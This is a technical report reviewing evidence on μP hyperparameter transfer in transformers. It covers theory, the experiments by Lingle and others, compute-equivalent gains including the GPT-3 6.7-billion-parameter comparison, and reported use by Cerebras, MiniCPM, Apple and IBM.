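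Width, depth, batch size, sequence length and training time determine the cost of a run, so a developer chooses them to fit a budget and hopes that the other settings still work at the new scale. The team had a theoretical reason to expect this only for width. For the rest, it relied on experiments with small transformers, where transfer generally held above minimums of 256 for width, 4 for depth, 32 for batch size, 128 tokens for sequence length and 5,000 training steps. Even above these minimums, the best initial variance changed with depth, and transfer across depth failed altogether in transformers that normalize activations after each block rather than before it.

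All the transferable settings have to scale correctly together. The paper shows why with a toy problem, in which the sum of n independent random numbers of typical size one is multiplied by c₁ + c₂, and the best result is supposed to have a typical size of 2. The sum has typical size √n, so the correct scaling is c₁ = s/√n, where s is the setting to tune. But if c₂ stays fixed at 0.1, the best value of s is 2 − 0.1·√n, which is 1 for a hundred numbers and −8 for ten thousand. Although c₁ is scaled correctly, the best s changes with n because it has to compensate for the unscaled c₂.

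### Lingle's tests

The GPT-3 experiment compared the tuned model with published baselines. Nobody swept learning rates on the target model itself, so a better rate might have existed. Lingle (2024) ran such sweeps in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, training transformers of width 128, 512 and 2,048, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters, at five learning rates spaced a factor of four apart. He counted a design as passing if the narrowest model's best rate was also the best for the other two.

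His baseline passed, and so did ten of fifteen variations on it. Among them were a different learning rate schedule, the standard initial variance for the output weights, and two activation functions that grow faster than their input, a property that *Tensor Programs V* had flagged as a possible problem. The five failures were more informative:

- Trainable gains, which are learned factors that rescale activations after normalization, broke transfer both as one factor per unit and as a single factor per layer. With one factor per unit, the best learning rate was 16 times lower at width 2,048 than at 128.
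- The usual attention scaling of 1/√d also broke it. Lingle kept d at 128 in every model, so the choice between 1/√d and 1/d amounted to a constant factor of about 11, which by the theory should not affect transfer at all.
- Weight decay in its common form shifted the best rate between the smallest model and the others.
- Lion, an alternative to Adam, failed in the same way.

Transfer worked with Lion when Lingle reran the smallest model with three random seeds. The attention failure also disappeared, but only when Lingle combined three seeds with more precise arithmetic. Transfer still failed with trainable gains and with weight decay. Models without gains did at least as well at the largest size, so a developer loses little by dropping the gains.

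Weight decay is harder to give up. Common software multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate, and μP lowers the learning rate for hidden layers as the network widens, so wider networks get weaker decay. When Lingle separated decay from the learning rate and tuned them as a pair, the best pair appeared to transfer. This result qualifies the 2022 paper's conclusion about weight decay, though he tried only three decay values.

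Lingle's largest experiment went from 2 million to 10 billion parameters, with these validation losses:

| Parameters | Width | Rate 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | 3.768 | **3.766** | 3.773 | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | 2.996 | **2.983** | 2.985 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | 2.477 | 2.459 | **2.456** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | 2.190 | 2.167 | **2.161** | 2.169 |

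The best learning rate doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Using the smallest model's best rate at 10 billion parameters would have raised the loss by 0.006. Weight decay may be responsible, since these runs used the common form of it that had failed the earlier test. When Lingle switched it off in the smallest model only, that model's best rate matched the largest one's. Even with the increase, these results are good evidence that the learning rate transfers, but they cover only one hyperparameter.

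### The puzzle of useful transfer

The table also shows that the small and large models have almost the same best learning rate, even though they perform very differently, with the lowest loss falling from 3.766 in the top row to 2.161 in the bottom row. *Tensor Programs V* described this puzzle but left it open.

Transfer is useful only if a network's best hyperparameters stop changing with width before its behaviour does. If the small and large networks shared their best hyperparameters because both were close to the same infinite-width limit, their losses would be close too, and there would be no reason to train the large one. The experiments showed that the best hyperparameters can settle first, but the theory did not explain why, or when a developer could count on it.

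Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved the simpler half of the problem, that the best learning rate converges as width grows. The proof covers networks that are chains of matrices with no activation function, trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset with a squared-error loss. The input and output weights stay at their initial values.

With these assumptions, the output after one step is a polynomial in the learning rate η. In μP the coefficients of η², η³ and all higher powers vanish as the network widens, so the output becomes a straight line in η and the loss a parabola, whose lowest point one can write down. For a single training example x with d entries and L trained layers, it lies at

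η = d / (L·‖x‖²)

At width n, the best learning rate differs from this limit by at most order 1/√n. In standard parametrization (SP), the output weights start √n times larger than in μP, so one step moves the output about n times as far. The best learning rate therefore falls towards zero as n grows.

Later steps are more complicated because the higher powers of η no longer vanish. With three trained layers, a term in η⁸ remains at the second step. Hayou uses the master theorem from Tensor Programs to show that the coefficients still converge. If the limiting loss is lowest at a single learning rate, the best learning rate converges to that value, which is not zero.

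This is the first theorem about hyperparameter transfer for networks of any depth. It doesn't cover nonlinear networks or Adam, where Hayou only observed transfer in small experiments. It also gives no speed of convergence beyond the first step, so it doesn't resolve the puzzle, which is about speed.

How fast is fast enough? Suppose that the loss at the best learning rate approaches its limit like A·n^(−α), and that the logarithm of the best learning rate approaches its own limit like B·n^(−β). Near its lowest point the loss curve is roughly a parabola with some curvature H, so a small error δ in the logarithm costs ½·H·δ². Copying the rate from a proxy of width n to a very wide target therefore costs about

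½·H·B²·n^(−2β)

while the improvement still to be had from widening is A·n^(−α). The square helps the developer. Even if α and β are both ½, a proxy 16 times wider has only 4 times less left to gain from width, but the cost of copying its learning rate is 16 times smaller. Transfer is useful when 2β is larger than α.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, study a criterion of this kind. They argue that a weak form of transfer can follow almost automatically from how losses and hyperparameters approach their limits, but they show with artificial examples that this alone need not save much compute. They conjecture that useful transfer also requires training to have a low-dimensional structure, and they report signs of it in networks trained with SGD and Adam. Such a structure would explain the puzzle if a few directions of change determined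 the best learning rate and settled at small widths, while all the others kept lowering the loss at larger widths.

### Which part of the rule does the work

The theory behind μP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows, that updates align fully with the activations they act on, and that the dataset doesn't grow with the model. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that none of these assumptions holds in practice. Transfer works anyway, so they looked for the reason.

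They trained transformers of width 128 to 2,048, with up to about a billion parameters, using AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. Their SP differs slightly from the default in common software because they divide its single learning rate by the width. It still differs from μP in four ways: the learning rates of the embeddings and of the normalization layers, the initial variance of the output weights, and the attention scaling. They trained all 16 combinations and scored each one on how well a simple formula predicted its losses, how sensitive the loss was to small errors in the learning rate as the width grew, and how much it worsened the loss at very large width.

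SP did better than its reputation suggests. Its best learning rate converged, and its final loss was only slightly worse than μP's. It was less predictable, with an error about three times as large, because training was unstable near the best learning rate. Holding the embedding learning rate constant across widths, as μP does, removed the instability and brought SP level with μP on all three scores. The instability returned when μP was given SP's embedding learning rate, which is 16 times lower at width 2,048 than at width 128.

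When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embedding layer's learning partway through training a μP model, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the increase was larger the earlier they did this. They cannot fully explain why a layer that learns too slowly would make training unstable.

Several of these results agree with Lingle's. In both studies, the initial variance of the output weights made little difference, probably because raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training gives the network time to recover from a poor initialization. The normalization layers also did no better with the high learning rate that μP assigns them, and the attention scaling mattered even though the head size was fixed. But the attention effect may not be real, because it disappeared in Lingle's study with more seeds and more precise arithmetic, and Kalra and Barkeshli used only one seed.

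*Tensor Programs V* argued that μP is the only abc-parametrization in which hyperparameters transfer across width. That now looks too strong for networks people actually train, since hyperparameters also transferred in SP with one corrected layer, although the theory still prescribes that correction. Other researchers attribute much of the transfer to weight decay, which bears on whether the theory was needed.

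When the best learning rate barely moves, the data fit both very slow and very fast convergence. Kalra and Barkeshli assume fast convergence in such cases and cap the exponents at 2, so a strongly favourable sensitivity score partly reflects that choice.

### Beyond width

When developers make a model wider, they usually also add layers, train on more data or adopt new architectures. The theory is less developed for these changes.

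A residual network with L blocks adds the blocks' outputs together, and multiplying each output by L^(−p) can keep the sum from growing or vanishing as the network gets deeper. At initialization the outputs partly cancel, so their sum scales as √L·L^(−p), which grows with depth if p is below ½. Training aligns the outputs, so the sum then scales as L·L^(−p), which shrinks toward zero with depth if p is above 1. Researchers disagree about which value of p to use between ½ and 1.

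*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) summarizes the dispute. *Tensor Programs VI* (2024) argues for p = ½ because it lets different layers learn different features. But for aligned changes from L blocks to add up to order one, each block's own result can change by only about L^(p−1). With p = ½ and 64 blocks, that is one eighth, and it shrinks with depth. Each block then responds almost linearly to changes in its weights, much as a whole network does in the kernel regime. *Tensor Programs VI* itself identifies this as a defect when a block contains more than one matrix, as transformer blocks do.

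Dey and colleagues (2025) therefore choose p = 1 in their method CompleteP, because the change in each block stays of order one only at that value. They observed transfer across depth with p = 1 but not with p = ½, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) observed it with both. Shigida and colleagues conclude that transfer with p = 1 is uncontested and that the rest is unsettled. The bounds on p and the linear behaviour come from derivations, but the evidence that the best learning rate for transformers stays the same as layers are added is empirical.

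**Training length and batch size.** Developers usually train larger models on more data, often a fixed number of tokens per parameter. At fixed depth and batch size, doubling the width then quadruples the number of training steps, which violates the assumption that the number of steps stays fixed. Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer in this setting was robust without weight decay and fragile with it. A theoretically motivated correction to the weight decay reduced the drift in the best learning rate but did not eliminate it.

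Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the inverse cube root of the amount of data, so it halves when the data increases eightfold. Earlier measurements on ordinary transformers gave the same exponent. The law is an empirical fit with no derivation. It seems to conflict with the 2022 observation that learning rates transfer across training time, though those experiments used small models and short runs, and a coarse sweep can miss a factor of two.

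*Tensor Programs V* observed transfer across batch sizes with the number of steps held constant. Lingle instead held the number of tokens constant and doubled the learning rate for a batch four times as large, following a square-root rule from earlier work on adaptive optimizers. With that correction, the best base learning rate was the same at all three batch sizes he tried.

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, rescales its weight and activation vectors to length one throughout training. It trains quickly, but Shigida and colleagues found that its best learning rate changed with both width and data. They tried to fix this with the same kind of term-counting that produced μP.

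In a vector of length one with n entries, each entry is typically about 1/√n in size. When the weights change, a hidden unit's output changes by the sum of n products, each a weight change of about η under Adam times one such entry. If all the products line up, the sum is about η·√n, and keeping it at the 1/√n of a typical entry requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n. If the products cancel like random numbers, the sum is only about η, and a learning rate proportional to 1/√n is enough. The team found partial alignment in real training runs, so they scaled the learning rate as n^(−3/4), halfway between the two exponents, and reported slightly better transfer than with μP. Their version, νGPT, takes its depth rule from CompleteP and its data rule from the cube-root fit. A hidden layer in a model 8 times wider, trained on 8 times the data, would use about a tenth of the original learning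 rate.

νGPT is therefore part derivation and part measurement. The form of the width rule comes from theory, but the quantity that theory had assumed, the degree of alignment, comes from experiment.

**Other architectures.** Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several attention heads share their keys and values. Lingle tested the extreme case, in which all heads share one set, and found that the learning rate transferred, but he did not derive a rule for it.

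A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the experts grow wider while their number stays fixed, the 2022 classification suggests treating their matrices as hidden weights and the router as an output layer, because the router turns n activations into a fixed number of scores. The width rules don't cover increases in the number of experts, and Kalra and Barkeshli list the scaling of experts among the conventions whose reliability still needs testing.

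Some recent models combine attention with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of positions. The 2026 work on learning rate transfer in these hybrids starts from the same problem with SP that motivated μP.

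## How much training efficiency the method gains

How much a transferable learning rate helps depends on what the developer would have done without it. μTransfer can reduce the compute needed for tuning. It can give the large model better settings, which lower its final loss for the same training compute. It can prevent failed runs, in which the loss climbs and the developer wastes the compute. It can also make small experiments a better guide to large ones, which helps a developer choose between architectures and optimizers as well as between learning rates. Few published experiments measure any of these effects separately.

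### Converting loss into compute

A saving in tuning is already an amount of compute, but a lower loss has to be converted. The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, supply a conversion. A language model's loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

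L ∝ C^(−α)

and estimates of α go as low as 0.05. A small percentage change in loss then corresponds to a change in compute 1/α, or 20, times as large, so a loss 2 percent lower is worth about 40 percent more compute. If α were 0.1, it would be worth about half that.

Lingle's runs give an idea of how much a wrong learning rate harms training at 10 billion parameters. The best of his five rates gave a loss of 2.161.

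| Learning rate, relative to the best | Loss | Factor of extra compute to make up the difference (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.169 | 1.08 |
| 1/2 | 2.167 | 1.06 |
| 1/4 | 2.190 | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2.238 | 2.0 |

Better tuning gains little for a developer who would have guessed the learning rate to within a factor of two, but one who would have set it eight times too low could reach the same loss with half the compute.

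### Translation, BERT and image models

The most careful comparison in *Tensor Programs V* used a small translation model with 40 million parameters. The team tuned three hyperparameters by random search, either on the model itself or on a proxy a quarter as wide. Both methods got the same compute, enough for 5 full-size runs or 64 proxy runs. Because the result of a random search depends partly on luck, the team repeated each search 25 times, then trained every winning combination from five random starting points. The scores below are BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations.

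| | Runs per search | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the full-size model | 5 | 33.62 | 35.00 | 35.35 | 35.45 |
| μTransfer from the proxy | 64 | 35.27 | 35.33 | 35.45 | 35.53 |

μTransfer mostly removed bad luck. It raised the 25th percentile by 1.65 points but the best result by only 0.08. With an equal number of runs, tuning the full-size model worked slightly better, so the proxy's advantage came from the number of combinations it let the team try. The default settings supplied with the translation software scored 35.40, a little above the median for μTransfer. Someone who already had those settings would have gained nothing from a typical search.

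Results were similar for a larger translation model with 211 million parameters. Three full-size runs used as much compute as 64 runs of a 15-million-parameter proxy. The team ran each search three times. Two of the three direct searches diverged and the other scored 25.69, while μTransfer scored between 25.94 and 26.42. The software's defaults scored 26.40. In both translation tests, copying the proxy's settings to the full-size model in SP made training diverge.

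For BERT, the team compared μTransfer with the published settings of Megatron, Nvidia's training software. Each training step took 22 times less compute for the proxy than for BERT-large, and the team trained the proxy for a tenth as many steps, so one proxy run took 1/220 of the compute of a full one. The 256 proxy runs together took slightly more compute than one pretraining of BERT-large. The test loss of BERT-large fell from 1.731 to 1.683, or 2.8 percent, and that of the smaller BERT-base fell from 1.995 to 1.970. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 86.3 to 87.0 percent for BERT-large. These gains measure what 256 trials can add to a baseline that the team considered well tuned, but not what μP adds to a good search, because the team ran no comparable search with SP. They tried SP only with the proxy's settings, and training diverged again.

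The image experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the parametrization. The team tried 64 hyperparameter combinations on a narrow image classifier, then used the best one to train a network eight times as wide under both μP and SP. SP trained without trouble here, reaching 76.75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. μP reached 77.16 percent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

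### GPT-3 at 6.7 billion parameters

The best-known result is the GPT-3 experiment, in which a proxy of 40 million parameters supplied the settings for a target of 6.7 billion. The team trained the proxy 467 times, with learning rates drawn from a range of three orders of magnitude. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, against 300 billion for the target. About a fifth of them diverged. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost this fraction of the target run:

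40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

The paper reports that the search used 7 percent as much compute as the target run. Much of the saving came from shortening the proxy runs. If every proxy run had used all 300 billion tokens, the search would have taken 2.8 times as much compute as the target run instead of 0.065 times. The theory doesn't cover shorter runs, so the team checked them empirically and found that the results at 4 and 16 billion tokens agreed well. But a search over such a wide range could easily miss a moderate drift in the best learning rate. If that rate falls with the inverse cube root of the data, as Shigida and colleagues later measured, the rate copied from 16 billion tokens was about 2.7 times too high for 300 billion.

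The team retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 hyperparameters as a baseline. The model tuned with μTransfer reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for the baseline. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.0 percent without worked examples, against 66.7 for the baseline and 70.9 for the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the baseline scored higher, 77.1 percent to 74.7, when both models were given a few worked examples. Across the whole set of tests, *Tensor Programs V* describes the tuned model as comparable to the 13-billion-parameter one.

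Taken at face value, this is a large gain. The loss is 2.5 percent lower, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute if α is 0.05 and 1.3 if it is 0.1. Matching a model twice the size suggests a factor of about two in compute, assuming both models were trained on the same amount of text.

But the paper reports that the two runs differed in more than their hyperparameters. The tuned model used relative attention, which represents the distance between two tokens. The baseline was supposed to use it too, but the team discovered after the experiments that it had used absolute attention, which represents each token's position in the text. The baseline also ran in 16-bit precision and the tuned model in 32-bit, and the team lacked the compute to repeat the baseline in 32-bit. The tuned model's learning rate decayed linearly, while the baseline's followed a cosine curve. This difference is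 partly due to the method, since the proxy runs had shown that linear decay worked better, but a developer can switch to linear decay without μP.

The baseline also used settings from the original GPT-3 paper that nobody had retuned for the newer code, while the μP model was tuned with hundreds of trials. With only one run of each model, we can't tell how much of the 0.05 difference came from better tuning, μP itself, the attention type, the schedule or the precision.

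The change of precision also added hardware time. The tuned model had first run in 16-bit too, but it diverged frequently because some numbers in the gradient calculation were too small for the format to represent. The team suspects that μTransfer had led to more aggressive settings, such as higher learning rates for some weights. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2025), in *u-µP*, estimate that the main resources needed for training fall roughly in proportion to the number of bits. If so, 32-bit training takes about twice the hardware time of 16-bit, which would have cancelled a gain of 1.6. The 7 percent figure and the comparison of losses are based on counts of arithmetic operations, so neither includes the extra time.

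### A better-tuned standard baseline

Blake and colleagues, at the companies Graphcore and Aleph Alpha, addressed the precision problem by combining μP with an earlier method called Unit Scaling. Unit Scaling inserts fixed multipliers so that all weights, activations and gradients start with a variance of one, near the middle of the range that a low-precision format can represent. About 70 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a transformer block could then run in 8-bit precision. They trained models of roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens this way. Every run converged, with no significant increase in loss over 16-bit training. This is good evidence that μP does not have to be unstable in low precision. The stability seems to come mostly from Unit Scaling, which addresses the range of the numbers directly, whereas μP only keeps that range from changing with width.

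The combination also reduced the number of runs needed for the hyperparameter search. In ordinary μP, the best value of one hyperparameter depends on the values of the others, so developers tune them jointly, and Blake and colleagues put the usual number of proxy runs in the low hundreds. In their small experiments, u-μP came close to its best loss after a sweep of 9 learning rates, with all other hyperparameters left at one. The larger models needed a somewhat more extensive search. A proxy of width 512 gave noisy results until the team doubled its width, and one multiplier inside the network mattered as well as the learning rate.

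Final model quality improved much less. Blake and colleagues' SP baseline used a single learning rate, lowered in inverse proportion to width, as Meta had done for its Llama 3 models. The u-μP models had a higher loss than this baseline for most of training and caught up only towards the end. At 7 billion parameters and 16-bit precision, u-μP did better on five of six benchmarks, mostly by about a point or less, and slightly worse on the sixth. The team calls the result competitive. This simple learning-rate rule was therefore enough for SP to match u-μP on final loss. Similarly, Kalra and Barkeshli found that SP with its learning rate divided by width ended only slightly behind μP.

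The same experiments cast some doubt on μP's rule of keeping the embedding learning rate constant as width grows. In small-scale tests up to width 4,096, Blake and colleagues got lower losses by reducing the rate in proportion to the square root of the width, though they offer no theoretical reason for doing so. Kalra and Barkeshli found that reducing it in proportion to the width itself causes instability, so the best rule may lie between that and a constant rate. Following μP exactly therefore misses some of the efficiency available from scaling learning rates correctly.

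### Comparing optimizers on small models

Developers also test new ideas on small models, and a wrong scaling rule can make a good idea look bad. Recent matrix-preconditioned optimizers such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat a layer's gradient as a whole matrix, whereas Adam handles each weight separately. They seemed to save a lot of compute in small experiments, but attempts to replicate this on larger models gave conflicting results. One team found that Muon needed half the compute of AdamW for models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Another found an advantage of at most 1.4 times, which shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

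Qiu and colleagues suspected that the cause was poor hyperparameters on the larger models, where careful tuning is impractical. They derived the μP learning rates for each optimizer, tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model of 190 million parameters, and scaled the settings up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept an advantage of about 1.4 times over AdamW at every size, even though AdamW's settings were also carefully scaled. When they held the learning rate and weight decay constant, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. When they reduced both in proportion to width, a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1 times.

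The factor of 1.4 measures the gain from changing optimizers. For Muon at the largest size, correct scaling raised that gain from 1.1 to 1.4, so scaling itself contributed a factor of about 1.3. A researcher who scaled Muon with AdamW's rule would have seen its advantage fade with size and might have given up an optimizer that saves more than a quarter of the compute.

The comparison counts only the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes, not the optimizers' own overhead. μP also supplied only part of the scaling rule. It prescribes constant weight decay, but Qiu and colleagues made weight decay proportional to 1/width because earlier experiments favoured it. The two parts of the rule mattered about equally. For some optimizers, μP failed to keep the best learning rate stable at realistic widths, and SOAP did not even pass the coordinate check. The researchers repaired this by splitting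 the weight matrices into blocks of fixed size or by fixing the spectral norm of each update.

The experiments also tested depth, using the CompleteP rule. For every optimizer tested, settings copied from a 3-layer model to models with as many as 192 layers gave a lower loss than standard parametrization (SP) did. The best learning rates in SP changed less with depth than with width, so a developer would lose less by ignoring the depth rule than by ignoring the width rule.

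### Where a fitted law did better

If tuning on a proxy takes little compute, a developer can tune more settings. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) compares separate hyperparameters for each module, or component, of the network with a single set for the whole network, in models of 7.2 billion parameters trained on 143 billion tokens. Both versions used settings transferred from smaller models, so the comparison measures the benefit of finer tuning, not the benefit of μP over SP.

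A team led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory made the opposite comparison, between μTransfer and one well-chosen learning rate for every layer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* tests both methods on mixture-of-experts models. For the fitted law, Zhou and colleagues trained SP models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters at six or seven learning rates each, on about 120 billion tokens. They found the best rate η for each size and amount of data, and fitted the formula

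η ∝ N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by 22 percent.

For μTransfer, they searched for the best learning rate and initial weights on proxy models with 2 billion parameters, trained on about 200 billion tokens. Their version added later corrections for depth, weight decay and training length to the 2022 rules. The target models had 4 and 12 billion parameters, of which 0.53 and 1.3 billion were active for any one token, and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

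The fitted law gave better results than μTransfer at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality text with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with the fitted law and 42.23 percent with μTransfer. On CMMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, the scores were 42.81 and 40.58 percent. At 12 billion parameters, the model trained with the fitted law was also ahead throughout training.

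Zhou and colleagues attribute this to changes in architecture. Their models use QK-norm, which normalizes queries and keys before the attention layer multiplies them. With it, the attention scores of SP models did not blow up with width. When the team left the normalization out of the calculation, the scores grew with width, as *Tensor Programs V* had described. On this account, QK-norm now solves one of the problems μP was designed for.

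They also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, the hidden layers, the output layer and the router with its experts, and found almost no benefit. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, the loss was within 0.01 of the loss with a single rate. By the conversion above, however, even a difference of 0.01 could be worth about 10 percent of compute. The best rates changed with width roughly as μP predicts. As the width tripled from 256 to 768, the best rate fell by a factor of 2.8 for the hidden layers and 2.4 for the output layer, compared with the factor of 3 that μP prescribes. The models also grew deeper, so the match may be partly accidental.

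The experiments show that μTransfer, even with later corrections, can lose to a carefully fitted law on a modern architecture at a realistic length of training. They are weaker evidence about how well μTransfer scales, because the targets were only 1.5 and 2 times wider than their proxies, while the GPT-3 target was 16 times wider. SP's problems grow with width, so μP helps least when the increase in width is small. The fitted law also had to extrapolate only from 3 to 12 billion parameters.

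The comparison also doesn't show why μTransfer did worse, because the team did not sweep learning rates on the μP target models. The copied learning rate may have been wrong, perhaps because of the correction for training length, or the μP models may have been worse at any learning rate. The team ran each method once at each size. Zhou and colleagues note that their results may not apply to dense models, in which every parameter is active, or to other learning rate schedules. They also note that they did not look for the size at which either method stops working.

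Both methods took a lot of compute. The 26 runs behind the fitted law took about 1.1 times the compute of the 12-billion-parameter target run, measured as active parameters times tokens. A single run of the 2-billion-parameter proxy took about 9 percent of the target run's compute, a larger share than the entire search took in the GPT-3 experiment. The study therefore tests which method finds better settings when a developer uses a lot of compute on both.

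Hyperparameters transferred well with μP in Qiu and colleagues' own runs, but they cite larger sweeps with Adam in which μP set the learning rate considerably too high. If the width changes by more than a factor of ten, they advise combining μP with careful scaling studies, for example by fitting a correction on top of it.

### What the saving in tuning is worth

How much compute μTransfer saves depends on the alternative. Suppose the final training run uses 1 unit of compute and μTransfer uses 0.07 units, as in the GPT-3 experiment, for a total of 1.07. Assume for now that every method produces an equally good model.

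| Alternative to μTransfer | Cost of tuning | Total cost | Total relative to μTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full-size tuning runs | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| A fitted law | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Copying published settings | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |

The factor of 3.7 applies to hardly any developer of a frontier model, because few would otherwise do three tuning runs at full size. At Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, those runs would cost about $1.5 billion. A developer that would never have paid for them doesn't save that money by using μTransfer, but does get a better-tuned model with a lower loss.

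The 10 percent figure for fitting a law is an assumption. The fitting runs of Zhou and colleagues used about 113 percent as much compute as their largest target run, and substituting that figure would raise the factor from 1.03 to 2.0. But a fitted law covers a range of model sizes and amounts of data. If a developer used it for ten models as large as that target, fitting would add about 11 percent to the compute for each. A proxy search can also serve a family of models, as it did for BERT, so spreading the compute over several models reduces the overhead of both methods.

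Reducing the proxy search's compute further would achieve little. If nine runs were enough, as in the small u-μP experiments, and each used as much compute as one of the longer GPT-3 proxy runs, the search would take about 0.3 percent of the target run's compute. Total compute would fall from 1.07 to 1.003 times that of the target run, a reduction of 6 percent. Compared with a fitted law that uses 10 percent of the target run's compute for tuning, the efficiency factor would rise from 1.03 to 1.10. It could not go higher, because even tuning that used no compute would save only that 10 percent.

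Differences in the final model's loss can easily outweigh differences in search compute. If a developer copied published settings and so set the learning rate four times too low, reaching the same loss would take 1.3 times the compute, according to the table based on Lingle's runs. μTransfer's search adds 7 percent, so the net gain would be a factor of about 1.2. If the copied rate were off by only a factor of two, the improvement would roughly offset the compute used for the search. The benchmark scores of Zhou and colleagues suggest that μTransfer reaches a slightly worse loss than the fitted law, which would wipe out its 3 percent advantage in the second row of the cost table.

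For a single training run, the evidence supports a gain of a few percent over a good existing scaling rule, and perhaps 20 percent to a factor of two over settings that fit badly. The upper end rests mainly on the GPT-3 comparison, which is confounded. These figures exclude the benefit of more reliable small experiments. That benefit might be larger, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs use only a minority of research and development compute. The optimizer study shows that a bad scaling rule can reverse the conclusion of a small experiment, but it covers models only up to 1.4 billion parameters. How often developers of much larger models would draw the wrong conclusion without μP depends on which scaling rules they already use.

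## Evidence that developers of large models use it

The best evidence that a developer used μP is its own technical report, because the people who trained the model wrote it. Released code is weaker evidence, since outsiders have to interpret it. Circumstantial signs, such as a citation or a researcher's change of employer, are weaker still, and rumour is the weakest. The evidence gets worse as the models get larger. Several companies report using μP, or a version of it, for models with up to 34 billion parameters, but its use in the largest commercial models mostly has to be inferred.

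### What developers report

The chip company Cerebras was an early adopter of μP, but only for some of its models. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes a main set of seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, that use the standard parametrization (SP), and five more models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, that use μP. For the μP models, the team tuned a 40-million-parameter proxy and used the same base learning rate, 0.006, at every size. They turned to μP because they had found it hard to predict good hyperparameters for the SP models, some of which became unstable with settings from earlier work.

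Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) used μP in *MiniCPM*, a project of Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, for models with 1.2 and 2.4 billion non-embedding parameters. They adopted the width rules and the later depth rules, but not the change to attention scaling. Because the depth rules have a known weakness in transformer blocks, the team tested whether the learning rate transferred. The best base rate stayed near 0.01 between 40 million and 500 million parameters, and a simpler test at 2.1 billion gave the same value. They chose the batch size from a curve fitted to runs with three smaller models.

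*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes two models built for a consumer product. One has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, while a larger one, of undisclosed size, runs on servers. Both use what Apple calls a simplified version of "µParam", another name for μP. Apple's engineers tried different learning rates on a proxy of width 768, found that the best lay between 0.01 and 0.02, and chose 0.01 to be cautious. In the server model, the scaling rule then cut the effective rate of the linear layers to about a tenth of that. Apple relied on this transferred rate for a long and expensive training run, which used 6.3 trillion tokens and 8,192 of Google's TPU chips. The rule kept the best learning rate stable as models grew, but for much deeper or larger models Apple found that the best rate was still slightly lower than the rule predicted.

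IBM combined μP with a fitted learning rate rule to train the four models in *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024), which have up to 8.1 billion parameters and were each trained on 10 to 12 trillion tokens. Its researchers searched for hyperparameters on smaller models and used μP to transfer them. For changes in batch size and training length, which the theory of μP doesn't cover, they used their own Power scheduler. It sets the learning rate in proportion to the batch size times a power of the number of training tokens, with constants fitted to experiments. In a description of an earlier 3-billion-parameter model, IBM reports that the two methods together let one set of hyperparameters work across model sizes, batch sizes, amounts of data and even architectures. IBM also used a power learning rate schedule in the first training phase, of 10 trillion tokens, for the later models in *Granite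 4.1 LLMs*. That schedule is the fitted part of the earlier method, so it doesn't show whether IBM still uses μP.

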